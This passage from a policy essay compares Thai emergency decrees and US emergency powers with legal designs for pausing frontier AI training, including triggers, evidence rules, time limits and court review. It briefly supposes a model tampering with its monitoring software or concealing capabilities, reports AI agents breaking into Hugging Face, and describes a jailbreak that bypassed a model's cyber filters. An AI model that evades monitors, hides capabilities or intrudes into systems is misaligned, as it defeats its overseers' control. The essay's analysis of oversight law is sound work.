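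On 14 February, eight days before those sections were due to start, Prayut Chan-o-cha's cabinet approved an emergency decree postponing them until 1 October. The government said it needed more time to buy equipment and officials lacked the necessary skills. ICJ and Amnesty International (2023) criticised the delay and said the use of an emergency decree appeared inappropriate. Thailand had passed the Act to meet its obligations under UN treaties on torture and enforced disappearance, according to CrCF's *Constitutional Court Reaffirms No-Delay of the Full Enforcement of the Act* (2023).

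Sources disagree about who was behind the petition. Thai PBS World's *Charter Court will consider petition against delay in anti-torture law enforcement* describes the petitioners as 99 MPs, mostly from the opposition. But The Nation's *Govt only buying time by seeking court review* (2023) reports that the government's chief whip, Nirot Sunthornlekha, led 100 MPs in seeking the ruling. The opposition party Pheu Thai accused the government of buying time, since a petition postpones parliament's vote. If The Nation's more specific account is right, the government's supporters asked the court to examine a decree they did not want the House to vote on.

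The petition argued that missing budgets, equipment and procedures were unrelated to the purposes in paragraph one. On 23 March, the judges agreed unanimously to hear the case and gave the cabinet and the national police chief fifteen days to submit their opinions and documents, according to the court's notice of that day.

On 18 May, the court ruled 8–1 that the decree did not comply with paragraph one. Thai PBS World's *Charter court strikes down decree to delay enforcement of anti-torture law* and Ngamkham's (2023) *Decree delaying anti-torture law shot down* both report this vote. Because the decree was void from the start, the four sections had legally been in force since 22 February.

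The judges could rule against the government by looking at the kind of reason it gave, without deciding whether the emergency was real. Even if the government was right that the police did not have enough cameras, being unprepared is not the same as protecting public safety.

An AI pause would probably pass that test easily. If the cabinet wrote that it was stopping large training runs because the resulting models might help people make biological weapons, that would be a public safety reason. Petitioners could reply that the forecast was weak or that the danger was years away, but those arguments mostly concern urgency. The cabinet could still lose if it justified the pause by saying that its new AI regulator needed time to hire staff and buy computers, because the decree would then resemble the one from 2023. Its drafters should explain the danger first and mention the regulator only as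 part of the plan for dealing with it.

The postponement in the 2023 decree would have ended after 221 days, but this time limit did not make the decree valid, since paragraph one concerns a decree's purpose rather than its duration. The government was also excusing its own officers from duties that protect detainees, whereas an AI pause would restrict private companies to protect the public. Judges may well be more suspicious of a government that exempts itself.

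### One decree in thirteen

The Constitutional Court of Thailand's statistics, updated in December 2025, list challenges in 1998, 2003 and 2004 under the 1997 constitution, and in 2009 and 2012 under the 2007 constitution. The court's *Rulings Nos. 29–30/2547* (2004) concerned decrees that amended the Penal Code and the Anti-Money Laundering Act. The terrorism provisions those decrees added are still in force, so that challenge evidently failed.

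Including the 2023 case and the government's win in the 2026 loan case, the total is at least seven cases and thirteen decrees. Only the 2023 decree is known to have been struck down.

One success in thirteen decrees is about 8%, but the number of cases is a better guide because the judges dealt with all four of the 1998 decrees together. One success in seven cases is about 14%. If those cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from less than 1% to about 58%, which is too wide to be much help to a government estimating its chances.

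The cases are not a random sample either. Cabinets presumably avoid issuing decrees that their lawyers expect judges to strike down, and MPs may file a petition to delay a vote or make a political point. Five of the seven cases were about taxes, borrowing or debt, and judges may defer to a government more readily on those subjects than on an order to stop a company's work. The government's only defeat came four days after a general election that had gone badly for Prayut's party, and judges may have found it easier to rule against a government on its way out.

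A simple majority requirement would have produced the same outcomes as the two-thirds requirement in the 1998, 2003, 2009, 2012, 2023 and 2026 rulings. All three decrees challenged under the 2007 constitution survived, even though petitioners could dispute urgency. Letting judges examine urgency may not help much if they ask only whether the cabinet acted in bad faith. A country that borrowed the Thai procedure for AI would need to give its judges a stricter test, such as whether the evidence gave the government reasonable grounds for its order.

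### Three triggers for an AI pause

That stricter test would need something definite to apply to, which depends on the trigger.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already occurred. This kind of trigger is the easiest for a court to check, because there are usually logs, witnesses and perhaps an invoice for the damage, but it is the least useful for stopping a training run before anyone is hurt. However, an incident need not be a harm, and the bill already covers a system that conceals a capability from a monitor. A law on training could take the same approach. If an unfinished model tampered with its monitoring software on day 30 of a run, the government could cite a specific event instead of a prediction, even though nobody outside the company had been harmed.

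The SAFE AI Act's test would be a "serious and immediate danger". That could justify acting before any harm occurs, but the word "immediate" makes the test hard to use for pausing training. In the 58-day example, a model on day 20 still has 38 days of training left, and the company might not release it for weeks after that. A court could reasonably decide that a danger two or three months away is not immediate. The test better suits a danger that exists during the run itself, such as when thieves are close to stealing the weights, or when engineers have connected a partly trained model to tools that it can misuse.

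The FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" is a little more flexible, since it covers an impending risk. Under either wording, the court would probably have to compare experts' forecasts. It could check whether the experts had used sound data and explained their reasoning, but it would struggle to decide which of two competent experts was right about a model that did not exist yet.

The third possibility is a measured capability threshold. The legislature would choose a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and the developer or an outside evaluator would test for it at intervals during training. Testing every fourteen days would give four results during the 58-day run, on days 14, 28, 42 and 56. If the model crossed the threshold on day 28, the government could order a pause based on something that had already happened, before any harm occurred.

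Under this approach, the legislature decides in advance that a particular ability is dangerous enough to justify a pause. The official then only has to establish that a model has that ability, and a court can check the finding. A test that finds the ability does not prove that anyone would misuse the model, but legislators can debate that question calmly beforehand, which is better than leaving it to a minister in the middle of a crisis.

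A test score is only an estimate of a model's true success rate. Suppose the threshold for a pause order is 50% on a set of 100 tasks, and the model completes 55. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so a 95% range for the true rate is roughly 45% to 65%, and the model might be below the threshold. With 400 tasks and the same 55% score, the range narrows to about 50% to 60%, which would just about justify the order.

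The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A developer could report the first figure and a regulator the second, and both would be correct. The second is probably more relevant to a cyberattack, since an attacker can often keep trying. The law would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how much effort testers must put into getting its best performance. Otherwise, training would continue while lawyers argued over those choices.

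A threshold can also miss a danger its drafters did not foresee. A sensible law might therefore use measured capabilities as the normal trigger and keep a broader power, with a shorter time limit and a heavier burden of proof, for other serious dangers. Of the three triggers, a threshold is the best basis for stopping a run early, provided the government can find out the result.

### Evidence inside the company

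In the Thai economic cases, the judges did not have to rely entirely on the cabinet for information. Export and unemployment figures are public, and in 2003 the court heard from economists at three universities. The six judges who opposed the excise taxes also relied on reports from bodies such as the Bank of Thailand.

An outsider might infer from chip purchases or electricity use that a company is training a very large AI model, but not what the unfinished model can do. The company has the checkpoints, the training logs and the test results, and it employs most of the people who understand them.

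Developers therefore have an advantage both before and after an order. The government may not know that it has a reason to issue one, and if it does, the company can choose which evidence to use in its defence. If the company had run twenty dangerous-capability tests and the model had crossed the threshold in three, it could show the court only the other seventeen. The government would have trouble challenging this without knowing about the three.

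The Thai court usually asks the cabinet for documents, as it did in 2023. In the 2026 loan case, it gave the cabinet seven days to send its explanation and evidence, The Nation reported. This works when the government holds the relevant facts, but in an AI case the judges would also need the power to demand documents from the AI company.

The developer's advantage is limited because it can have the logs without understanding them. OpenAI needed four days to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Employees may warn the authorities, and rival companies may pass on suspicions, but a government should not have to depend on either, and a rival would have an obvious interest in seeing a competitor stopped.

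Making bad test results a ground for a pause could make the problem worse if the law did nothing else, because a company that feared the result might stop testing or test half-heartedly. The law would also have to require the tests, set their dates, and give an independent party enough access to run them. The FRONTIER Act's assessors and the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would both help, especially if they reported directly to the government.

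A reasonable compromise on the burden of proof would require the government to persuade the court that the model is dangerous, and the developer to hand over its test results by a fixed date. If the developer refused, the judges could assume that the missing results were unfavourable. They could examine trade secrets in private. Making the developer prove that its model is safe would be harsh, since nobody can yet prove that about a frontier model, and every order would stand. It would be just as unfair to make the government prove the danger with evidence it cannot obtain.

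In one respect, judges could review a pause order more easily than a Thai emergency decree, because a saved checkpoint of the model stays the same while the court considers the case, whereas a flood or recession changes. If the order required the company to save a checkpoint on the day training stopped, court-appointed experts could test the same model that had worried the government. They would need the company's help and some computing power, though far less than the training run itself. If the model turned out to be well below the threshold, the judges would have a much better reason to end the pause than a guess about whether the minister had been sincere.

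## Whether emergency powers end on time

A government can have good evidence for a pause and still keep it going too long. An expiry date does little to prevent this if the people who want the power can renew it themselves. Thailand's 2005 emergency law limits every declaration to three months, yet the southern border provinces have had a declared emergency since July 2005. In the United States, where the limit is one year, some emergencies have lasted decades.

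### What the 2005 law allows

The law defines an emergency very broadly. In the Office of the Council of State's translation, section 4 covers any situation that affects or "may affect" public order, endangers the security of the state, or could put part of the country in difficulty. Emergency measures must also be necessary for one of many listed aims, including people's "normal living".

The prime minister and the cabinet decide how long an emergency lasts, because they can extend it by three months any number of times. Section 5 requires the prime minister to end the declaration when the emergency is over, but only the prime minister decides when that is. A committee under a deputy prime minister advises the prime minister and the cabinet, and it includes the commanders of the army, navy, air force and police. Its members are largely the people who use the powers, so their advice to extend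 an emergency is not very independent.

In a "serious situation", officials can detain a suspect for seven days with a court's permission. They can ask the court to extend the detention seven days at a time, up to a total of 30 days. After that, they must use ordinary criminal procedure.

The law sets a hard cap on how long people can be detained, but not on how long the emergency can last. Under Section 10, the official in charge of an emergency area can issue regulations on the prime minister's behalf, but they lapse unless the prime minister issues regulations on the same subject within 48 hours. The drafters evidently knew how to write a limit that the person using a power cannot extend alone, but they applied it to subordinates and not to the government.

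Officials who keep a measure going too long risk little personally. Section 16 bars the administrative courts from reviewing measures taken under the law, and section 17 protects officials from civil, criminal and disciplinary liability if they acted in good faith, without discrimination, and no more harshly than was reasonable and necessary. Victims can still seek compensation from the officials' agency. Within two weeks of the law's publication, the UN Human Rights Committee warned that this immunity would make it harder to punish abuses. It also found that the law did not sufficiently limit which rights the government could suspend.

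### The southern border provinces

Within days, Thaksin's government used the new law to declare an emergency in Pattani, Yala and Narathiwat, three mostly Malay Muslim provinces where an insurgency had flared up the year before. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet approved the 85th extension, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. In October it extended the emergency again, to 19 January 2027, according to the broadcaster Thai PBS (2026). That was the 86th extension, and by January the emergency will have lasted 21 and a half years.

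A few extensions were shorter than three months. In September 2023, Srettha Thavisin's new cabinet extended the emergency by one month, which might have been a step towards ending it, but three-month extensions resumed in October.

The emergency has at least shrunk. The July extension covered 18 districts, according to RYT9. The three provinces have 33. In the other 15, and in four districts of neighbouring Songkhla, the government uses a milder law, the Internal Security Act. In September it renewed its declaration under that law for a year, RYT9 reported. So a district that leaves the emergency still has special security rules, which the cabinet reconsiders less often. Districts can also return to the emergency. In April 2026 the cabinet took Su-ngai Kolok, a border district in Narathiwat, off the Internal Security Act list, and it is not among the Narathiwat districts exempt from the emergency.

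The government justifies renewal by citing continued violence, and the violence has continued. In July 2026 attackers killed five paramilitary rangers in Narathiwat, and the local task force used its martial law powers in response, Thai PBS reported. A month later the authorities there imposed a curfew after several bomb and arson attacks in one evening, according to The Star's *Narathiwat imposes curfew after multiple bomb and arson attacks* (2026).

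But the same attacks could count against the emergency, since 21 years of special powers have not prevented them. It is very hard to know how much worse the violence would have been without those powers. Ministers can cite an increase in attacks as evidence that they need the powers, or a decrease as evidence that the powers are working. An AI pause would raise the same problem, because several months without an incident could mean that the danger was never serious or that the pause was preventing it.

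Human-rights groups have long objected to how the security laws combine in the south. Soldiers can hold a suspect for seven days under martial law before the emergency law's 30 days begin, so together the laws allow up to 37 days of detention without charge.

### Covid-19 and the Bangkok protests

Prayut Chan-o-cha's government declared a nationwide emergency on 26 March 2020 because of Covid-19. It argued that it needed a single command over the ministries and provinces, which the 2005 law provides by transferring ministers' powers to the prime minister. The cabinet extended the emergency 19 times, mostly by one or two months, and let it end on 30 September 2022. The shorter extensions gave the cabinet more chances to end the emergency, but do not seem to have made it end sooner.

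The emergency's ban on gatherings also applied to political rallies. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, a legal aid group, counted more than 1,400 people charged under the 2005 law for protests in this period. The government said the rules were about public health. Courts later dismissed dozens of the cases.

In August 2021 the Civil Court suspended a regulation that banned news likely to cause fear and let the telecoms regulator cut off the internet access of people who spread it. The judges found that the 2005 law gave the prime minister no power to cut off the internet, and Prayut withdrew the regulation within days. Although the administrative courts were excluded from reviewing emergency measures, the Civil Court could still suspend this one. But its ruling applied only to that regulation, and the emergency lasted more than a year longer.

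In October 2020, student-led protesters were demanding Prayut's resignation and reform of the monarchy. Early on 15 October, Prayut declared a "serious" emergency in Bangkok, on top of the nationwide one, and banned gatherings of five or more people. The government cited the obstruction of a royal motorcade and threats to national security and the economy. UN human-rights experts called the declaration an attempt to stifle peaceful protest.

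Tens of thousands of people gathered anyway. On 21 October the Criminal Court overturned an order to shut down Voice TV, a broadcaster critical of the government. Prayut lifted the Bangkok emergency the next day, about three weeks before it was due to end.

| Declared emergency | Began | Ended | Extensions | Government's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border provinces | July 2005 | Still in force, currently to 19 January 2027 | 86 | Insurgency |
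| Nationwide | 26 March 2020 | 30 September 2022 | 19 | Covid-19 |
| Bangkok | 15 October 2020 | 22 October 2020 | None | Protests |

### Endless renewal and quiet permanence

An approved emergency decree has no expiry date, so the cabinet never has to defend it again. The 2005 law began as such a decree, and nobody has to decide periodically whether to keep it. Ministers must, however, decide about four times a year whether to extend the state of emergency in the south. Journalists report the decision, and the cabinet sometimes removes a district from the emergency.

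Governments can therefore easily keep renewing a declared emergency, while an emergency decree can easily become permanent with little notice. Permanence is probably worse for a measure that should be temporary, because opponents have no renewal date to organise around. However, routine renewals can make an old power look recently reviewed.

*Permanent Emergency*, an article by Johnson, a student editor at a Temple University law journal, describes the emergency that President Hollande declared in France after the terrorist attacks of 2015. It was originally for 12 days, but extensions kept it going for two years. Shortly before it expired in 2017, parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into permanent law, including the powers to restrict people's movements and close places of worship.

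A government could do the same with an AI pause by letting the order expire and putting its main restrictions into a licensing law. That might be a good outcome if legislators examined the new law on its merits, but they might rush to pass it because the pause was about to end.

### Evidence from many countries

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared 351 current and former constitutions using 31 variables, such as who declares an emergency and who must approve it. They report that in 2017 only 35.9% of constitutions both set a time limit and required the legislature to approve extensions, up from just under 19% in 1979. They found that 15% of emergency provisions banned dissolving the legislature during an emergency, a rule that would fix one of the gaps in the Thai decree procedure.

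These figures describe only what constitutions say. Emergency powers in ordinary statutes, such as Thailand's 2005 law, fall outside them.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, compared 853 emergency declarations with the constitutions in force at the time. They classed 115 (about 13%) as unlawful and found that autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break constitutional rules. The 2024 book version counts three kinds of breach: declaring an emergency unlawfully, breaking the rules during it, and continuing it beyond the constitutional limit. It also finds that unlawful emergencies are more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

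The other 87% did not necessarily end when they should have, because a count of unlawful emergencies misses those that weak laws allow to last too long. Thailand's southern emergency, for example, could last another 21 years without breaking the time limits in section 5.

It is also unclear how much stricter rules help. In the 2022 study, emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Governments that expect to lose a vote may skip it, or more rules may just give governments more to break. The pattern was different during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions were both associated with a higher risk. These are correlations from an unusual period, in which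 more governments declared emergencies at once than ever before (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021, *This time is different?*). Still, they are a reason not to assume that a government with a good record will respect its own limits in a crisis.

Emergencies may also damage the institutions that are supposed to end them. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. At that rate, a 4% risk of erosion in a normal year would rise to 7% in an emergency. Emergencies may not cause all of this increase, because a leader who already plans to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare one.

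A training pause would not stop anyone from voting, publishing or protesting, so it should avoid much of this risk. The risk would apply if a government imposed the pause through a general state of emergency, because that would also give the government powers over protesters and the press.

### Annual renewal in the United States

In the 1970s a US Senate committee tried to count the emergency powers Congress had given to presidents. The committee used the only searchable database of federal law, at an Air Force facility in Colorado, to look for words such as "invasion" and "insurrection". It found more than 470 powers, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

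The National Emergencies Act followed in 1976. Some old emergencies, including one from 1933, were still in force. After two years, the Act ended the powers that depended on them, with a few exceptions. This worked because a president who wanted to keep those powers would have needed a new law.

In the National Emergencies Act, Congress chose a weaker rule for future emergencies. The president declares an emergency by proclamation and names the powers that officials will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. No one else has to approve the notice. The Act requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this requirement.

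President Carter declared an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little 2025, History.com). According to Little, around 40 emergencies were in effect in January 2025. President Trump then declared eight more, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. That would make about 48 if none had ended, which matches the number in The Preamble's title. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, cites data showing that 25 emergencies have lasted ten years or more.

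The United States is less alarmed than the total suggests. Many of these emergencies exist because the main US sanctions law works only while an emergency is in force. If a president let the Iran emergency end, some of the sanctions on Iran would lose their legal basis. Israel has also been in a state of emergency since 1948, and Johnson notes that one reason for extending it is to preserve rules that depend on it. Once other laws rely on an emergency, even people who agree that the original danger has passed have a reason to keep it in force.

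Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 it passed two resolutions to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall (POGO's *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act*), and he vetoed both. After the first veto, the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. In April 2023, President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, which he had already planned to end a month later.

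The 1976 Act originally let both chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional, and Congress then amended the Act. A country with a similar constitution should therefore make an AI pause expire automatically rather than rely on its legislature to cancel it.

American reformers want roughly this for all national emergencies. Goitein (2024), in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, argued for reform before a Senate committee on behalf of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Several reform bills would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, wants both Congress and the courts to restrain the president, and quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would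 tend to kindle emergencies".

### Limits that could hold for an AI pause

The most reliable limit is a date the executive cannot move, like the one that ended the old American emergencies. But governments look for ways around such dates. According to the State Legislative Leaders Foundation's *Who's in Charge Here?*, many US states end an emergency automatically after 15, 30 or 60 days unless someone extends it. Wisconsin's limit is 60 days unless the legislature extends it. During the pandemic, Governor Tony Evers issued a new declaration whenever the old one was about to run out, until the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 in March 2021 that he could not.

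A cap on an AI pause should therefore cover new orders based on the same facts, as well as orders under other laws. Otherwise a government could extend the pause by combining powers, as Thai soldiers do to reach 37 days of detention. The FRONTIER Act limits its 45-day provisional orders fairly well, since the Secretary cannot simply reissue them. Its limits on final orders are weaker because the Secretary can renew those orders any number of times. A 90-day order with 86 renewals would last more than 21 years, about as long as the southern Thai emergency. The Secretary would have to make a new finding each time, which is more than section 5 of the Thai law requires, but these findings could become routine.

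If the danger remains when the pause reaches its hard cap, the legislature can pass an Act to continue it. If the legislature cannot find a majority after six months of warnings and evidence, the pause probably lacks the support that a long halt would need.

A more flexible option is to require a larger share of the legislature's votes the longer an emergency lasts. Bjørnskov and Voigt describe one such rule, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator". A simple majority can approve the first two months. The next two months need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later period 80%.

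In Thailand's 500-member House, those thresholds would be 251, 300, 350 and 400 votes. Anutin's coalition has 292 seats, so it could approve the first two months on its own, but it would need eight opposition votes for the next two months and 58 for the two after that.

The escalator would also give a minority a lot of power. At the 80% stage, 101 MPs could end the pause, so an AI company would need to win over only about a fifth of the House. This could be disastrous if the models were becoming more dangerous. The damage is limited because the same coalition of 292 could still replace the expiring order with an ordinary Act, which would go through committees and amendments. The escalator would then mainly move a long pause from emergency procedure to normal lawmaking, which is sensible.

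South Africa's constitution lets parliament extend a state of emergency for the first time by a majority of its members, but requires 60% for later extensions. During Covid-19, the government did not declare a state of emergency. It used a disaster law that let a minister extend restrictions by a month at a time, and it did so until April 2022. This suggests that governments will avoid a strict procedure if an easier one is available, though it does not show that the 60% rule is useless.

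A narrow order is also harder to use for other purposes. Thai police could use the Covid-19 emergency against protesters because its ban on gatherings covered rallies. An order that covered only training runs above a certain size could not be used that way. Unrelated rules have also come to depend on the American and Israeli emergencies. That would be less likely with a narrow pause, and the legislature could forbid other laws from depending on it.

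### Whether a pause on a few companies would end sooner

Narrow emergency orders can last a long time. The Iran emergency, which mainly restricts the Iranian government's property and dealings with that government, has lasted since 1979, and most Americans never notice it. The southern Thai emergency covers 18 districts far from the capital. By contrast, the Covid-19 emergency affected everyone in Thailand and ended after two and a half years, while the Bangkok emergency provoked huge protests in the capital and ended within a week. Four cases are weak evidence, especially since the pandemic eased and the insurgency did not, but they fit the idea that emergencies last longest when the people they burden have little influence over the government.

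AI companies are few but influential. They can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and a pause would cost them money every day. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the 50,000 chips in the earlier example cost $2.4 million a day, or $216 million over 90 days. The companies could recover some of that by using the chips to run existing models, but they would still lose time to foreign competitors. They would complain to ministers constantly, so a training pause is probably more likely to end than an emergency in a poor border region.

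Other pressures would tend to prolong the pause. A minister who lifted it would take the blame for any disaster that followed, while few voters would blame a minister for extending it by three months. A company that had just released a new model might quietly prefer its rivals to stay paused. The danger that prompted the pause also might not recede as a flood does, because nobody knows how long it will take to make the models safe.

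The companies' influence could also end a pause too early. If a government gave in to lobbying after 60 days, the emergency would end promptly, but the model would be no safer than before. Legislators voting on a renewal would need better evidence than the companies' complaints and the minister's fears. The law could require independent evaluators to run new tests on the saved checkpoint and any added safeguards, and to publish the results two weeks before each vote.

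## Whether review comes in time

A company that has to stop training as soon as an order takes effect wants that order reviewed within a week or two, well before any expiry date. Two government actions in mid-2026 suggest how long review takes. Thailand's cabinet borrowed money by emergency decree, and the Constitutional Court and the House both examined the decree afterwards. The US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models by letter, then lifted the restrictions itself 18 days later.

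Neither government stopped a training run. The Thai decree concerned loans, and the American letter concerned models already in use.

### The Thai loan decree, May to August 2026

- **5 May.** The cabinet approved a draft decree allowing the Finance Ministry to borrow up to 400 billion baht, half for relief from high energy prices and half for the energy transition.
- **9 May.** The government published the decree in the Royal Gazette, and it took effect the same day. The ministry had until 30 September 2027 to finish borrowing.
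- **11 May.** Opposition parties submitted a petition from 133 MPs to the Speaker of the House.
- **18 May.** The Constitutional Court accepted the case and gave the cabinet seven days to explain itself.
- **4 June.** The court asked for written opinions and evidence within another seven days.
- **9 July.** The court upheld the relief half unanimously and the energy transition half by 7–2.
- **26 August.** The House was due to debate the decree, and by 28 August it had approved it by 285 votes to 141.

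The court ruled 59 days after the opposition submitted its petition, within the 60-day limit. By then the decree had been in force for 61 days. If a company had started the 58-day example training run on the day the decree took effect, the run would have finished three days before the ruling.

Parliament was slower. The House debated the decree on day 109, nearly seven weeks after the court had allowed the debate to proceed. Thairath's *400 Billion Baht Loan Approved Smoothly!* (2026) reports that the decree passed comfortably, with 285 votes in favour, more than the 251 the House would need to override a rejection by the Senate.

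The government did not wait for the court's review. On 12 May, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said the petition would not disrupt his plans, because the decree was already law. Asked about a backup plan in case he lost, he replied, "There is only one plan — to help the people" (The Nation Thailand). The opposition had asked whether the ministry should hold back the energy transition money until the court ruled, but the court did not suspend any of the borrowing.

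The ministry planned to raise the first 175 billion baht for a consumer subsidy scheme called Thai Help Thai Plus. According to Thai Examiner, it would issue promissory notes in four monthly tranches of around 35 billion baht and raise the rest through longer bank loans. The first payment was due on 1 June. The Public Debt Management Office reports that debt under the decree rose by 35 billion baht in June, so the ministry borrowed at least that much, roughly a billion US dollars, while the case was pending. If it issued July's tranche in the first nine days of the month, the total was closer to 70 billion baht.

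The government had used about 9% of its borrowing limit before the ruling, or perhaps twice that. The decree took full effect at once, and the share stayed this low mainly because of the monthly schedule. A government in more of a hurry could have borrowed much more.

### If the court had struck the decree down

A decree that fails in court is void from the start, so a ruling against this one would mean the ministry had borrowed 35 billion baht under a law that never legally existed. Pakorn Nilprapunt, the deputy prime minister for legal affairs, acknowledged in May that such a ruling would be retroactive and cause problems for actions the government had already taken, according to Thairath's *Pakorn Confident Government’s 400 Billion Baht Loan Will Proceed Smoothly* (2026).

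He did not explain what would happen to the loans. The banks had already lent the money, and the government could hardly have refused to repay them because of its own mistake. It would probably have needed a new Act to confirm the debt, or a settlement under other laws. Taxpayers would have repaid the loans either way, and nobody could have recovered subsidies that people had already spent.

The opposition's strategy made this outcome less likely. It objected mainly to the energy transition money and said it was not trying to block the relief. Sirikanya Tansakul, deputy leader of the People's Party, expected that a partial defeat might affect only the transition plan, while borrowing for relief went on (Thairath's *Mai” Affirms No Impact on Compensation as Opposition Files Constitutional Court Review* (2026)). The two judges in the minority would have struck down only the transition half.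 If they had prevailed, there would have been little to unwind, because the first loans were for the subsidy scheme.

The best moment to prevent trouble was 18 May, when the court accepted the case. The decree was nine days old, and the first payment was still two weeks away. If the judges had suspended the borrowing that day and later ruled against the government, nobody would have had a loan to repay. Pakorn said the projects would continue "unless the court orders a suspension", so he evidently thought the judges had that power. But a suspension would have made families struggling with energy prices wait until July for help that turned out to be lawful.

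Losing such a case also damages a cabinet politically. Pakorn said the government would have to resign if the decree failed, and gave this as a reason to trust it not to bypass parliament carelessly. A minister who expects to lose office over a bad decree has some reason to check it first, though the threat is weaker for a government that is about to lose an election anyway.

Abhisit Vejjajiva, whose government won the 2009 loan case, now leads the opposition Democrat Party. He accepted the July ruling, but his party worries that it sets a precedent for unnecessary borrowing (Thairath's *Democrat Party Accepts Constitutional Court Ruling* (2026)).

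### The American order against Anthropic, June 2026

Anthropic had released one very capable model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.
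- **12 June.** At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even its own employees in the United States. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night.
- **15 June.** Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
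- **26 June.** In a second letter, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline.
- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Fable 5 returned worldwide, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

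*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

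Both grounds were legally doubtful. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the department had treated remote use of software as not being an export, and companies relied on this. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner. Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible. He thinks export law fits a model's weights best, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model.

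The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Its account, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), reports that Lutnick cited the laws and threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions would last "until further notice".

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic believed the government had acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says officials gave it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the examples Anthropic reviewed, this method had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Government and private testers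 had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a jailbreak that worked universally. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

The government's supporters describe a more serious danger and a less cooperative company. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it allowed "the operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors. Amazon's warning is hard to dismiss because it stood to lose money if the model went offline. Sacks also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

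Perez recounts that Anthropic restored Fable 5 after training a new filter that blocked the bypass. This supports the government's claim that the safeguards had a flaw, but it does not show whether the flaw was serious enough to justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders could not judge that without seeing the evidence.

Rozenshtein calls the episode "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic, which his department was already fighting in court. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such cases, whether or not Anthropic was in the right.

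LawAI's article *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticizes improvised powers, and that criticism applies even if the order was justified. The article also argues that the federal government should start acquiring expertise as soon as possible, because building it takes more than a few months. Without that expertise, officials might still rely on a rival company's researchers for their evidence, even under a better statute.

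On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what the factual basis of the order was, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. It is reasonable to want to know these things on the first day of an order. Two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced their own emergency bills five weeks later.

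### What Executive Order 14,409 permits

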